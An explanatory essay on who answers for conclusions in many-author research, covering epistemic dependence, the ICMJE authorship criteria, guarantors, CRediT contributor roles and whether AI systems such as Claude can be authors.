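# Contributor roles and guarantors: who answers for a conclusion with many authors

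## Why can no single author vouch for a large paper?

Scientific journals use contributor roles and guarantors to show who is responsible for a paper with many authors. A contributor role is a label, such as "software" or "formal analysis", for what a named person did. A guarantor is a named person who accepts accountability for the whole work. Both are used alongside older authorship criteria, first drawn up by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) in 1985, which set out what someone must do to be listed as an author. As research moved from individuals to teams, editors came to want these measures because nobody in a large team can check everything in the paper.

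The average number of authors per article in PubMed, the National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical literature, rose from 2.81 for 1980–84 to 6.38 for 2020–23, according to the library's *Number of Authors per MEDLINE®/PubMed® Citation*. Six people can still read one another's work, and much longer lists remain rare, but they are becoming more common. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) found that papers with more than 20 authors rose from 0.41% of the total in 2010–14 to 0.97% in 2023–25 across six fields. The recent share was 3.80% in physics and astronomy and 1.80% in medicine.

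### Epistemic dependence

Epistemic dependence means having to accept a claim on someone else's word because one cannot check the evidence oneself. The philosopher John Hardwig, in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), expressed it as a formula: person B has good reason to think that person A has good reason to believe p, where p is any claim that evidence could settle. B's reasons concern whether A has the training and has done the inquiry. They add nothing to the case for p, just as learning that her cardiologist is excellent gives a patient no new facts about her heart.

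Hardwig counts B's belief as rational even if B cannot carry out the inquiry, judge its merits or even follow it. Someone who tried to think for themselves about everything would be left with crude and untested beliefs. Scientists depend on others too. They seldom repeat one another's experiments, and most of the references in a paper's footnotes are appeals to authority.

Hardwig's main example was a particle physics paper that a team of 99 submitted in 1983. The team had photographed charmed particles, which live for a tiny fraction of a second, in a bubble chamber at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. William Bugg, one of the 99, described the work to Hardwig. Building equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years. Some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five regional groups divided the analysis, which meant looking through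 more than two million pictures and measuring 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that showed charm. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years on its third of the data. If the other groups worked at the same rate, the whole experiment took about 280 person-years.

Besides lacking the time, no single author had the expertise to do all the work. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could make the revisions to theory that their result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have designed and maintained the machine. According to Hardwig, many of the authors would not even know how their colleagues had reached a given number in the article.

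Hardwig described a chain of five people. A knows one fact, m, and B knows another, n. C has not checked m but knows that A knows it, and knows that m implies a further claim, o. D takes n from B and o from C, and knows that the two together imply the conclusion, p. E takes p from D. Nobody holds the evidence for every step. Hardwig rejected the conclusion that nobody knows p, because it would mean that most team science does not produce knowledge. That left two options. Either D and E know p "vicariously", without possessing the evidence, or the group knows p and no member does, so each can say "we know" but not "I know". He thought the second might be easier to accept.

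In another paper, from 1991, Hardwig focused on trust. As Rolin summarises the argument in *Trust in Science*, much of today's science needs teams because gathering and analysing the evidence takes too long or costs too much for one person. Team members have to take one another's word.

Philosophers have largely agreed, though Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, objects that trusting a colleague differs from relying on one. To trust is to assume that the colleague has good reasons for what they report. To rely is to assume only that the colleague is capable of having good reasons and is trying to have them. A baseball manager relies in this way on a hitter who will miss more often than not. The distinction seems right, and reliance may describe cautious collaborators better than Hardwig's picture does. But it gives an author weaker grounds for vouching for the paper to a stranger,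 because someone who merely relies on the team's statistician believes only that the statistics may well be right.

### Five thousand authors

In May 2015, thirty-two years after the charm paper, *Physical Review Letters* published *Combined Measurement of the Higgs Boson Mass in pp Collisions* (2015), the first joint paper by the ATLAS and CMS Collaborations. Each collaboration runs one of the detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. The paper had 5,154 authors, about fifty times as many as the charm paper. According to Physics Today's *First joint ATLAS and CMS paper sets record with 5154 authors* (2015), nine of the paper's 33 pages covered the experiment and the data, and the other 24 listed the authors.

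The result was a mass of 125.09 GeV (giga-electronvolts, a unit physicists use for particle masses), give or take 0.24. It combined four measurements, from two kinds of decay in each of two detectors. The detectors use different technologies, and each team calibrated its own. The fit that combined the measurements had about 300 nuisance parameters, which are quantities that aren't of interest themselves but that the analysis has to estimate, such as the error in a detector's measurement of a photon's energy.

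The result also depended on judgement. For the joint analysis, ATLAS adopted a more flexible treatment of one of the decays, which CMS had already been using, and this shifted ATLAS's mass measurement by about 20 MeV, roughly a twelfth of the final uncertainty. The shift was small and the physicists reported it openly, but a member who had spent the previous decade on another part of the detector would have had to accept it on the word of colleagues.

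The 5,154 names came from the membership of the two projects, as the philosopher Habgood-Coote points out in *What's the Point of Authors?*. Many members had contributed nothing to the research or the writing, or had not read the paper, and a significant number had died before it came out. Physics Today reported that the teams list everyone because they see no fair way to split the credit. The names are in alphabetical order, so their position doesn't show who contributed most. For years the first author of ATLAS papers was Georges Aad, then a relatively junior physicist, until a colleague called Aaboud displaced him in 2016, as AIP's *From Lone Genius to Wisdom of the Crowd* recounts. Collaborations of this size review their papers internally before submission, but the byline doesn't show who did the reviewing.

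### Credit and responsibility

A byline gives people credit for a piece of work and assigns responsibility for it. Smith and Williams-Jones (2011) observe in *Authorship and Responsibility in Health Sciences Research* that both are easy with one author and become hard with many. One of their examples is GUSTO, a trial of heart-attack treatments whose 1993 paper had 976 authors.

As teams grow, giving credit and assigning responsibility call for different bylines. Researchers need publications to win posts, promotion and grants, which favours a long byline. Journal editors want one short enough that everybody on it was close to the work and could defend its design and findings. Leash, in *Is It Time for a New Approach to Authorship?* (1997), describes a survey of who had done what. In 1994 Shapiro and colleagues took 200 papers with at least four authors each and asked the first author which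 of six main research tasks each person on the byline had contributed to. The 184 replies suggested that 26% of the authors had made no substantial contribution to the conception, design, analysis, interpretation or writing, and that 6% had made none to any of the six tasks. These figures are rough, because first authors are not neutral witnesses to their colleagues' efforts, but readers of the papers could not have told such authors from the rest.

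The desire for credit may now be a stronger reason for adding authors. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, analysed 17 million articles and found that the average number of authors rose in all 23 fields they examined between 2000 and 2024; in computer science it rose from 2.6 to 4.6. When they divided credit for each paper equally among its authors, the average researcher's yearly output fell by about 10% between 2000 and 2020. They suspect a growing number of honorary authors, who have not contributed enough to qualify for the byline. Much of the literature calls this "gift" authorship. But big teams also lose time to meetings and coordination, which would lower output in the same way, and publication counts cannot separate the two causes.

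"Responsibility" is itself a loose word here. Habgood-Coote, drawing on work in moral philosophy, finds three senses in it:

- **Attributability** is having done the work. A claim is attributable to the people whose efforts produced it.
- **Answerability** is the duty to give reasons for a claim when challenged, and to defend or withdraw it.
- **Accountability** is being open to praise, blame or sanction for how the work turned out.

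If a junior statistician on a drug trial makes a coding error, the faulty analysis is attributable to that statistician. But the person best placed to answer a critic may be a senior colleague who designed the statistical model, and the hospital may hold the head of the trial accountable for not arranging a second check. A single author is responsible in all three senses, so nobody needs to distinguish between them, but in a large team these responsibilities are spread across different people.

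Answerability is the hardest of these to share among many authors, because answering for a paper requires understanding it. Habgood-Coote compares publishing a paper with asserting something in conversation. On the view he adopts, speakers should assert only what they know, and should defend or retract a claim when someone objects. When several thousand people each know only a fraction of the case, none of them meets that standard individually. Hardwig's "we know" may let the group count as knowing the conclusion, but a critic who raises an objection still needs a reply from a particular person.

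Two American research frauds of the 1980s showed what can happen when people take credit for papers without taking responsibility for them. John Darsee, a cardiologist at Harvard, and later Robert Slutsky, a radiologist at the University of California, San Diego, published many fraudulent papers and listed as co-authors colleagues who had little or no involvement in the research. Leash writes that this gift authorship helped get the papers published. When questions arose, some of the colleagues who had been happy to accept the credit disowned the papers, to the dismay of the editors who had published them. The ICMJE wrote its criteria partly to stop gift authorship.

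Epistemic dependence explains only some of this. The physicists in Hardwig's example did their own share and could not have checked everyone else's, while Darsee's and Slutsky's honorary authors had no real share to answer for. The two kinds of author look the same on a byline, but a remedy for one may do little about the other. An editor can remove people who did nothing, but no rule will give a bubble-chamber physicist the time and training to check the work of 98 colleagues.

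### Composite conclusions

The difficulty is greatest when a conclusion rests on parts from several specialties, so that no one contributor can verify all of it. This may be called a composite conclusion. Even a paper by three people may well contain one if they come from three disciplines. A paper does not contain one, however many authors it has, if they all did the same kind of work and any of them could have checked the rest given time.

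In 2021, a study of surgery during the Covid-19 pandemic overtook the Higgs paper, with 15,025 authors according to Guinness World Records' *Most authors on a single peer-reviewed academic paper*. It drew on more than 140,000 patients in 116 countries and concluded that people waiting for elective surgery should get Covid-19 vaccines ahead of the general population, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Covid-19 study scoops scientific world record*. Such a recommendation needs hospital records of who fell ill and died after an operation, an estimate of how well the vaccines protect, and a comparison of the deaths a dose would prevent in a surgical patient and in somebody else. A surgeon who sent in thirty patients' records can answer for those records, but a different specialist has to judge whether the estimate of protection was sound.

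Suppose a group of experts concludes that releasing a certain AI model would make a biological attack more likely. Hardwig's chain fits this case closely. A, who tests AI systems, finds that the model gives correct help with a difficult laboratory procedure. B, a security researcher, knows that users can get round the model's safeguards. C, a virologist, accepts A's test results and adds that this procedure is what defeats most amateurs, so more of them could now succeed. D puts these findings together and writes the conclusion, which E, a government minister, reads. D's work is the synthesis step, the reasoning that joins the parts into one claim. It needs no laboratory and is easy to overlook, but it relies on further assumptions, for instance that some people would want to attempt an attack and that nothing else would stop them. The conclusion could therefore be wrong even if A, B and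 C are all right about their own parts.

Members of a panel reporting on such a subject are in the same position as a large paper's authors. Each can check only a fraction of the evidence, but all of them sign the same conclusions. A minister who doubts one of those conclusions needs to know which member can give the reasons for it and whether anyone will answer for the whole report.

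## What does the ICMJE ask every author to answer for?

Medical editors tackle this problem at the byline. Under the ICMJE's rules, people can be authors only if they accept some responsibility for the whole paper, including the parts that others did. The current version, the ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, sets four criteria:

1. The author contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data.
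2. The author drafted the paper or critically reviewed its intellectual content.
3. The author gave final approval to the version for publication.
4. The author agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means ensuring that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part get a proper investigation and an answer.

The ICMJE joins its four criteria with "AND" in capitals, so someone who meets only three of them isn't an author. The contribution criterion lists alternatives, so a doctor who collected the data and a statistician who analysed them can both meet it. In 2013 the writing criterion called for "revising" the draft critically, but it now calls for "reviewing" it critically, so a co-author who reads closely and finds nothing to change can now meet it. Approval means agreeing to the publication of the final text. These three criteria concern what an author did before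 publication, whereas the fourth, accountability, is a promise about what the author will do afterwards.

A team must list as authors everyone who meets all four criteria and no one else. This rules out honorary authors, who don't meet the criteria, and ghost authors, who do but are left off the byline. Raising money, generally supervising a research group or polishing the English doesn't by itself qualify someone as an author. The team should thank such people in the acknowledgments, with their written permission, because readers may take a name there as an endorsement of the findings.

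Authors should also be able to say which co-authors are responsible for which other parts of the work, and they should have confidence in the integrity of those co-authors' contributions. An editor can test whether authors know who did what by asking them. An author who knows this can direct a critic to the person who produced a doubtful number, even without knowing how it was produced. Confidence is harder to test. The ICMJE doesn't specify what it should rest on, so an author could profess it after working with a colleague for ten years or without having thought about the matter at all.

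### From "appropriate portions" to the whole work

Before 2013, the ICMJE said each author should be able to take public responsibility for "appropriate portions" of the content. That suited a team with a strict division of labour, since a cardiologist could answer for the cardiology and a statistician for the statistics, but it also gave authors an excuse. Rosenberg, Bauchner and colleagues explained in *The New ICMJE Recommendations* (2013) that some authors, when faced with inquiries about misconduct, had said they hadn't worked on the part in question and told the inquirer to "ask someone else". In response, the committee added the accountability criterion, which asks every author to look beyond their own part.

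The editors gave the example of a clinician who qualifies as an author by designing a study and caring for its patients. She should have full confidence in the co-authors who handle the statistics. To be an author, she must also agree to ensure that questions about their analysis are resolved.

Suppose a reader points out that a percentage in one of the trial's tables cannot be right, given the number of patients. Under the old wording, the clinician could have given the statistician's name and done nothing more. She can still pass the question on, but now she has to follow up if no answer comes or the answer makes no sense. She does not have to redo the analysis herself, but she may need to ask another statistician to look at the data or tell the journal that something is wrong.

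"Accountable for all aspects of the work" therefore means less than it seems to. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that most authors cannot take part directly in every aspect of a study. They say authors remain accountable for the whole by knowing who did what, avoiding collaborators whose integrity or quality of work raises concerns, and helping to resolve questions that come up. They also expect each author to understand the "full scope of the work", which presumably means knowing what the parts are and what each is for, since the clinician in their example isn't expected to be a statistician.

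The criterion makes every author responsible for ensuring that somebody answers for each claim, but not personally answerable for every claim. Authors can do this even for work they cannot check, so the rule, unlike a duty to verify everything, is compatible with epistemic dependence. But a clinician who cannot judge the analysis may not be able to tell a good reply from a bad one, and when many people share a duty, each may assume that another is dealing with it.

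Under the ICMJE's recommendations, the corresponding author deals with the journal during submission and review, and should be available after publication to respond to criticism and requests for data. Editors should still send copies of all correspondence to every author, so that nobody can claim not to have known about a complaint. The corresponding author's job is mainly to communicate, and it doesn't include a guarantor's promise to answer for the whole work.

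Resolving a question about a study usually requires access to the data, which a commercial sponsor may control. In January, the ICMJE (2026) added that all authors should be able to review the data behind the results. Where academics collaborate with people outside academia, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. Research agreements with sponsors should expressly provide for access, and editors may ask which authors had it. These provisions make the accountability criterion more practical, because an author whose sponsor denies access to the database can do little about a complaint except forward it. However, a team can comply even if only one author opened the files, as long as the others could have.

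### Large groups and disputes

Large groups have to follow the same four criteria. Ideally they decide who will be an author before the work starts and confirm the list before submission. Every author must approve the final manuscript and fill in an individual disclosure form. Each should also be able to take public responsibility for the work and have "full confidence" in the accuracy and integrity of the other authors' work. The ICMJE's general rule is less strict, asking for confidence in co-authors' integrity without mentioning accuracy, even though members of smaller teams are more likely to know one another.

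The ICMJE writes its rules for medical journals, but under them the Higgs paper would have had to drop many of its 5,154 names, because members who hadn't read it could not have meaningfully approved the final version.

A group can also put its own name on the byline, with or without the names of individuals, but it then has to identify which members are authors. MEDLINE, the National Library of Medicine's database, will list individual members if a note with the byline says where their names appear and whether they are authors or "collaborators". Listing a surgeon who only sends in patients' records as a collaborator is sensible, because the surgeon gets a searchable credit without claiming to answer for the study's conclusions.

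Disagreements over the byline are common, and the ICMJE keeps editors out of them. The authors decide together who qualifies and in what order the names appear. If they cannot agree, the institution or institutions where the work was done should investigate. Anyone who wants to add or remove an author after submission must explain why and get signed agreement from all the authors, including the one joining or leaving. Leaving disputes to institutions makes sense because editors can't easily find out what happened in a laboratory. But it means that a junior researcher with a grievance against a professor has to rely on the university that employs them both.

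Universities may not be well prepared for this job. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* (Kiermer, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the websites of the 146 American universities with the highest level of research activity. All but one had authorship guidelines. Only 61 of those 145 (42%) explicitly connected credit with accountability, and 25 (17%) did so in the first paragraph. Fifty-nine (41%) told prospective authors to meet and discuss authorship.

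The count excluded universities that only linked to outside guidelines such as the ICMJE's. Including them, at most nine, would raise the share to no more than 48%. *Integration of Credit and Accountability Principles in Authorship Policies of Science Journals*, an abstract by Hosseini, Adams and colleagues on the same project, has slightly different figures, with 59 universities making the connection and 38 making it at the top of the guideline. By either count, a minority of universities made the connection. A web page is weak evidence of how a university handles a dispute, but it is where a researcher with a problem would probably look first.

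Hosseini and colleagues examined the policies of 13 publishers, journals and scientific bodies. Five had adopted the ICMJE's guidelines, and seven recommended CRediT, the standard list of contributor roles.

### Every author, or at least one?

Kiermer and her co-authors want guidelines to rest on transparency, credit and accountability. They treat credit and accountability as inseparable, which explains what is wrong with honorary and ghost authorship. An honorary author did nothing, so cannot answer for the work and deserves no credit, while a ghost author ought to answer for it and so deserves to be named. But this link does not settle how much each author has to answer for.

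Under their recommendations, every author is accountable for their own contributions, and "at least one team member" is responsible for the quality and integrity of the whole. Kiermer and colleagues think it may be unrealistic to expect more in multidisciplinary research, because some authors lack the expertise to review the entire manuscript. They keep the ICMJE's accountability criterion almost word for word, but apply it to "at least some authors" rather than to every author, and add that the resolution of any question should be documented.

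They would also relax the writing criterion. In a large collaboration, someone may gather the data or write the analysis code without drafting or reviewing the paper. Kiermer, Bibbins-Domingo and Skipper (2026), in *A responsible authorship culture is needed and it is a collective responsibility*, argue that the tradition of rewarding only "intellectual contributions" often keeps such people off the byline. They were writing for the publisher PLOS and the journals JAMA and Nature, which have some power to change the practice. A working group convened by the US National Academies produced the longer paper, but according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Scholars Focus on Credit, Accountability, and Transparency in Scientific Authorship Guidelines* (2026), it isn't an official National Academies publication.

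For a very large team, the proposal looks more realistic than the ICMJE's rule, because a critic can hold one named person to a duty more easily than several thousand people who all share it. But most authors could again reply "ask someone else" to a question outside their own part, although the team would now have to name that person. The proposal also gives ordinary authors less reason to be careful about whom they work with. Under the ICMJE's rule, a clinician has a reason to find out whether her statistician is any good before the paper appears, because she will have to deal with the complaints if he isn't.

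### Papers with no qualifying author

Because an author must meet all the criteria, a paper can have no qualifying author, even if the experiment behind it is excellent. Suppose one researcher designs and runs an experiment, then moves to another job. A professional writer turns the laboratory notes into a paper. The head of the laboratory, who has done neither, reads the final version and approves it as a formality. The researcher fails the writing criterion, the writer fails the contribution criterion and the head of the laboratory fails both. Critics of the ICMJE call such a paper an orphan paper.

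The ICMJE says teams must not disqualify a colleague by denying them the chance to meet the writing and approval criteria. Everyone who meets the contribution criterion should be able to help draft, review and approve the manuscript. In the example, the laboratory would have to send the draft to the researcher who left. If the researcher reads it critically, approves it and accepts accountability, the paper has an author.

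This deals with the most likely case, in which a senior colleague excludes or forgets somebody. It doesn't help if the researcher has died, cannot be found or refuses to answer for a paper that other people wrote. It doesn't help the writer either, since nobody has to offer the writer a chance to design the experiment. Matheson, who had worked as a medical writer for 15 years, argued in 2011 that drug companies benefited from this because they could emphasize the role of academic authors and downplay that of commercial writers, whom the criteria kept off the byline and whom readers would find only in the small print. The accountability criterion added in 2013 did not change this, because someone who only writes still doesn't meet the contribution criterion.

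*On plurality and authorship in science* (2018), a letter replying to Moffatt, one of the critics, defends the criteria. It argues that the revised version captures the essentials of authorship (intellectual contribution and accountability) and clearly separates legitimate authors from ghost writers and honorary ones. That seems fair as a description of what an author should be, but in orphan papers these qualities may be spread over several people, none of whom has them all.

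### AI systems as authors

The ICMJE does not allow AI systems to be authors. *Use of AI by Authors*, part of a section added in January 2026, states that authorship requires responsibility for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work, which chatbots and similar tools cannot take. Humans are therefore responsible for anything in a submission that involved AI. Authors must disclose AI use when they submit, and failing to do so may count as misconduct.

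Other publishers also exclude AI tools from authorship. Most follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, an organisation that advises journals. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) quotes the committee's reasoning that AI tools cannot take responsibility for a submission and, because they are not legal entities, cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. In the survey by Kiermer and colleagues, every journal with a policy on AI authorship excluded AI tools because they cannot be held accountable.

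"Cannot be responsible" is truer of AI systems in some senses than in others. A result can be attributable to a system whose work produced it, and the system can offer reasons for a claim, perhaps better ones than an honorary author could. But there is no obvious way to hold it accountable. A journal cannot usefully ban it, and a university cannot discipline it. Even if it generated a sentence agreeing to all four criteria, a critic would still have to turn to the people who run it.

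A mathematics paper from December 2026 is a hard case for the rule. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space, a kind of infinite-dimensional space, must map some smaller closed part of the space into itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that doesn't. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that Anthropic posted the five-page paper on 2 December under the byline "Claude, Anthropic". According to a note at the end of the paper, an internal research version of Claude, the company's AI model, found the proof on 14 November. Anthropic researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude to improve the writing.

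Claude plainly meets the ICMJE's criterion for contribution and probably the one for writing, but it fails the one for accountability. The researchers could take on accountability, and they seem to have done enough on the text to meet the writing criterion, but their contribution is in doubt. If confirming a finished proof counts as analysis, they could be the paper's authors and disclose the use of Claude. If it doesn't, no one qualifies as an author, because Claude can't answer for the work and the researchers didn't do it. The ICMJE's safeguard was not written for this situation, because it gives contributors a chance to write and approve the paper, whereas the researchers would need credit for a contribution.

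The ICMJE makes humans responsible for AI material, but this only partly solves the problem. The rule works well for a doctor who uses a chatbot to edit a paper about her own patients, since she qualifies as an author anyway. But if the main intellectual work came from the system, the rule does not make anyone qualify as an author.

The lack of an accountable author matters less here than it would in a drug trial, because outsiders can check the mathematics themselves. Anthropic published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the previous ones. Go Check Yourself rebuilt that version from its source files for *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) and ran it through three separate proof checkers, all of which accepted it. As Anthropic acknowledges in its files, no machine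 checks that the Lean statement matches the one in the paper, so the auditors also read the Lean statement and confirmed that it expresses the Hilbert-space problem.

But the ICMJE also expects authors to answer for integrity and originality, which Lean cannot check. On 5 November, nine days before the proof was complete, Claude read a construction from an October result by OpenAI on a related and more modest problem. The paper acknowledges the debt. If a mathematician thought the paper owed more to earlier work than it acknowledges, Anthropic would have to investigate what the model had read and decide whether to amend the text, because the model is internal and nobody else could do so.

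One alternative is to name the company as the author, as OpenAI did with a paper that the blog Computational Complexity discussed in May 2026. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had said that the achievement belonged to the whole company and that it would be wrong to single out the people at the end of the process. The blog's closest comparison was a Higgs paper that carried the ATLAS Collaboration's name. A company is at least a legal entity, and it can correct or withdraw what it publishes. The ICMJE would still want to know which people at the company were the authors.

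Naming the people who checked a proof also helps a little. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) presented an earlier paper by Claude on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. It reported that two of the company's mathematicians had validated the work, and it thanked two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, for examining it at short notice. Their scrutiny gives readers a reason to believe the result, but it doesn't commit any of the four to dealing with complaints about it.

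In January 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer to the invariant subspace problem was yes. Within days, a gap turned up that they could not close. They withdrew the paper and promised not to announce anything further until other specialists had reviewed the work. A reader who found a flaw in their paper could write to either of them, but the 2026 paper's byline names only a model and a company.

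## What do the CRediT roles record, and what do they leave out?

The ICMJE expects authors to know which of their colleagues did which part of the work, but a byline doesn't show this to readers, so many journals also print a contribution statement. CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, provides a standard list of 14 roles for authors to use in these statements.

The idea for the CRediT roles came out of a workshop at Harvard University on 16 May 2012. Hames's *Report on the International Workshop on Scholarly Attribution* gives two reasons for holding it: careers and funding depend on who gets credit for research, and it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a paper's integrity if outsiders can't see who did what.

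Some journals already collected contribution statements, but each in its own format. *Beyond authorship* (Brand, Allen and colleagues, 2015) describes how a small group from the workshop drafted a common list by analysing acknowledgements and free-text statements. The group tested the list on recently published authors in 2013 and published it in Nature in 2014. A working group of 17 people from publishers, funders and universities then revised it. Among other changes, they added validation, the role for checking results. They released the taxonomy in 2015.

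The US National Information Standards Organization (NISO) later took over the taxonomy from CASRAI, the research-administration group that had hosted the revision (CODATA, euroCRIS and NISO, 2022). According to NISO's *CRediT*, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved CRediT as a standard on 14 January 2022, and NISO published it on 8 February. The 14 roles stayed the same.

One person can have several roles. When several people share a role, the statement may also mark each person's contribution as lead, equal or supporting. Brand and colleagues recommended that the corresponding author assign the roles and that everyone named be able to check them. They also wanted statements to include people named only in the acknowledgements. The table below shortens the definitions in NISO's *CRediT, Contributor Roles Taxonomy* (2022).

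| Role | What the person did |
|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Had the ideas or shaped the research goals |
| Data curation | Cleaned, annotated and maintained the data |
| Formal analysis | Analysed or synthesized data with statistical, computational or other formal techniques |
| Funding acquisition | Obtained the money |
| Investigation | Ran the experiments or collected the evidence |
| Methodology | Designed the method or created models |
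| Project administration | Managed and coordinated the research |
| Resources | Supplied materials, patients, instruments or computing |
| Software | Wrote or tested code |
| Supervision | Oversaw and led the research, or mentored others |
| Validation | Checked that results and other outputs could be reproduced |
| Visualization | Prepared figures and other displays of data |
| Writing – original draft | Wrote the first draft |
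| Writing – review & editing | Reviewed, commented on or revised the text |

### Converting a statement

Suppose five people publish a trial of a blood-pressure drug. They conclude that the drug prevents strokes and that it saves hospitals more money than it costs. Their contribution statement, in ordinary prose, reads:

> R.B. and T.W. designed the trial. D.F. recruited the patients and collected the data. H.K. analysed the strokes and M.S. analysed the costs. R.B. wrote the paper and the other authors commented on it. T.W. obtained the funding and supervised the project.

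R.B., the corresponding author, now has to put this into CRediT form. "Designed the trial" could mean conceptualization, methodology or both. R.B. asks T.W., and they agree that R.B. had the idea and T.W. worked out how to test it.

Recruiting the patients is harder to classify. NISO's definition of resources includes supplying patients. But Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)*, give a list of example tasks for each role, and it puts recruiting participants under project administration. R.B. follows the list. The result is:

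> R.B.: conceptualization, writing – original draft. T.W.: methodology, funding acquisition, supervision, writing – review & editing. D.F.: investigation, project administration, writing – review & editing. H.K.: formal analysis, writing – review & editing. M.S.: formal analysis, writing – review & editing.

A reader now knows who had the idea and who designed the method, which the prose left unclear. The reader can also see that nobody has the validation role. That doesn't prove nobody checked the results, but it is a reason to ask. Because the terms are standard, a hospital that needs someone to design a trial could search many papers at once for people with the methodology role.

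But the conversion also gave H.K. and M.S. identical entries, although H.K. studied strokes and M.S. studied costs. A reader who doubts the savings could tell from the prose version to write to M.S. With only the CRediT version, that reader might write to H.K., who may know nothing about hospital budgets. A journal can avoid this by printing both versions.

Another corresponding author might well have converted the statement into different roles. *Open Research Indicators*, by Arthur, Barnett and colleagues, summarises a 2024 project by Coles in which researchers read detailed descriptions of other people's contributions and sorted them into CRediT roles. They often disagreed about how many roles a person should get and which ones. Some categories were vague, and others, such as supervision and project administration, overlapped.

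### The roles nearest to accountability

The example tasks are partly a response to this vagueness. The CRediT standing committee, which maintains the taxonomy for NISO, held two online workshops in September 2022, where participants asked for examples of what each role covers. The committee presents its list of examples as illustrative, so authors needn't follow it. Five roles on the list come closest to showing who could answer for a paper's conclusions.

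The **validation** label doesn't show what someone checked, how thoroughly, or whether the check succeeded, though it sounds the most promising of the roles because somebody who has checked a result has grounds to vouch for it. Its examples range from replicating results to running a pilot test of a questionnaire. Hosseini and colleagues' own paper lists four of its five authors under validation, yet reports generating and analysing no datasets. It does quote adoption figures from another study, but a reader couldn't tell which of the four had checked them, if any had.

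**Supervision** is similarly broad. It covers ensuring the quality of a team's output, which is close to what an editor would want from someone answering for a paper. It also covers giving colleagues personal or professional advice. A laboratory head who reviewed every table and a mentor who met a student twice a year could both have the role.

**Formal analysis** is more useful to a critic because it usually identifies the people who produced a number, but they may not be the best people to defend it. If the statistical model was a poor choice, the person to ask is whoever chose it, who may be listed under methodology instead.

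**Writing – original draft** shows who first put the conclusions into words, unless every author has the role, as all five do in Hosseini and colleagues' paper. **Writing – review & editing** covers both critical review and copy-editing, so an editor can't use it to tell whether someone meets the ICMJE's writing criterion, which requires critical review of the intellectual content.

The CRediT roles all describe something a person did, usually before the paper appeared. None of them commits anyone to explaining, defending or withdrawing the conclusions. No role covers approving the final text, so a contribution statement can list everything an author did without showing whether the author agrees with the result.

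The taxonomy's designers never meant it to settle who is an author. Most of the questions they received during the 2014 public consultation came from people who thought it would. In their 2026 paper, the standing committee's members repeat the official guidance that "CRediT is NOT intended to define what constitutes authorship".

In the 2015 paper that released CRediT, Brand and her four co-authors described their own contributions in CRediT terms, and two of them, Liz Allen and Jo Scott, had no writing role. If the statement was complete, neither would have met the ICMJE's writing criterion, although the paper didn't appear in a medical journal and didn't have to follow it. The five also thanked 14 other members of the working group for reviewing the taxonomy and added that these people were "not responsible for the content of this article". They had to write this in an ordinary sentence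 because no CRediT role could express it.

### Adoption

In 2024, 848,841 works used CRediT, or 22.5% of those eligible, according to a study that Hosseini and colleagues cite. That is fast growth for a taxonomy released nine years earlier. The eligible works were original research articles, preprints and conference papers with full text available through Dimensions, a publications database.

Uptake varies a lot between publishers. PLOS requires CRediT in all its journals, while others started on a smaller scale and made it optional. Elsevier, MDPI, Springer Nature and Frontiers have published the most papers with CRediT roles. Rates of use are highest in engineering, the biomedical and clinical sciences, biology and chemistry. China has the most papers with CRediT roles, followed by the United States, India and the United Kingdom.

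A group that reviewed the study on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, urges caution about such comparisons. The study often gives absolute numbers, so a big publisher or country will rank near the top even if it uses CRediT no more often than others. Some fields and publishers may also make full text available more often, which would distort the rates. And an author may fill in the roles only because the journal requires it, so widespread use doesn't show that people take them seriously.

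Even the total is an estimate, because much of the information is not machine-readable. In a fully structured article, each role sits in a labelled field beside the author's name, where a computer can read it directly. Many journals instead collect the roles as text at the end of the manuscript, so anyone counting them has to search that text. Older submission systems had no place for anything else, and publishers' systems often can't exchange the data with the indexes that would use it.

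Arthur and colleagues found out how hard it is to detect CRediT statements by text mining in a pilot with several British universities. Two organisations ran text-mining programs on the universities' 2023 articles. Digital Science found CRediT terms in 1,507 of 17,679 articles, or 9%, and OpenAIRE found them in 2,344 of about 12,500, or 19%. The two sets of articles differed, and the programs also differed in accuracy. When university staff checked 150 articles from each set by hand, they found that Digital Science's program had caught 35% of the CRediT statements and OpenAIRE's had caught 93.5%.

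Many of the errors had simple causes. Digital Science's program didn't recognise the heading "CRediT authorship contribution statement" on some Elsevier papers as the start of a contribution statement. OpenAIRE's program sometimes cut a statement short when an author had more than four initials. Authors also wrote that somebody "conceptualized the study" instead of using the exact name of the role. Digital Science later raised its detection rate to 83% on the same sample, but with more false positives. The 22.5% figure comes from a later version of its method.

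Crossref, the organisation with which publishers register their articles, is trying to fix this in its records, which previously allowed only one role per contributor. Version 5.5 of its schema, the template for these records, accepts several roles per person as well as the CRediT terms. On 21 June, *A Look at the "Story of Crossref's Metadata Development"* (Price, 2026) relayed Crossref's statement that this version was not yet out, but Crossref has since announced its release in *Schema 5.5 now available*. Rogue Scholar, an archive of science blogs, began using the new version within days.

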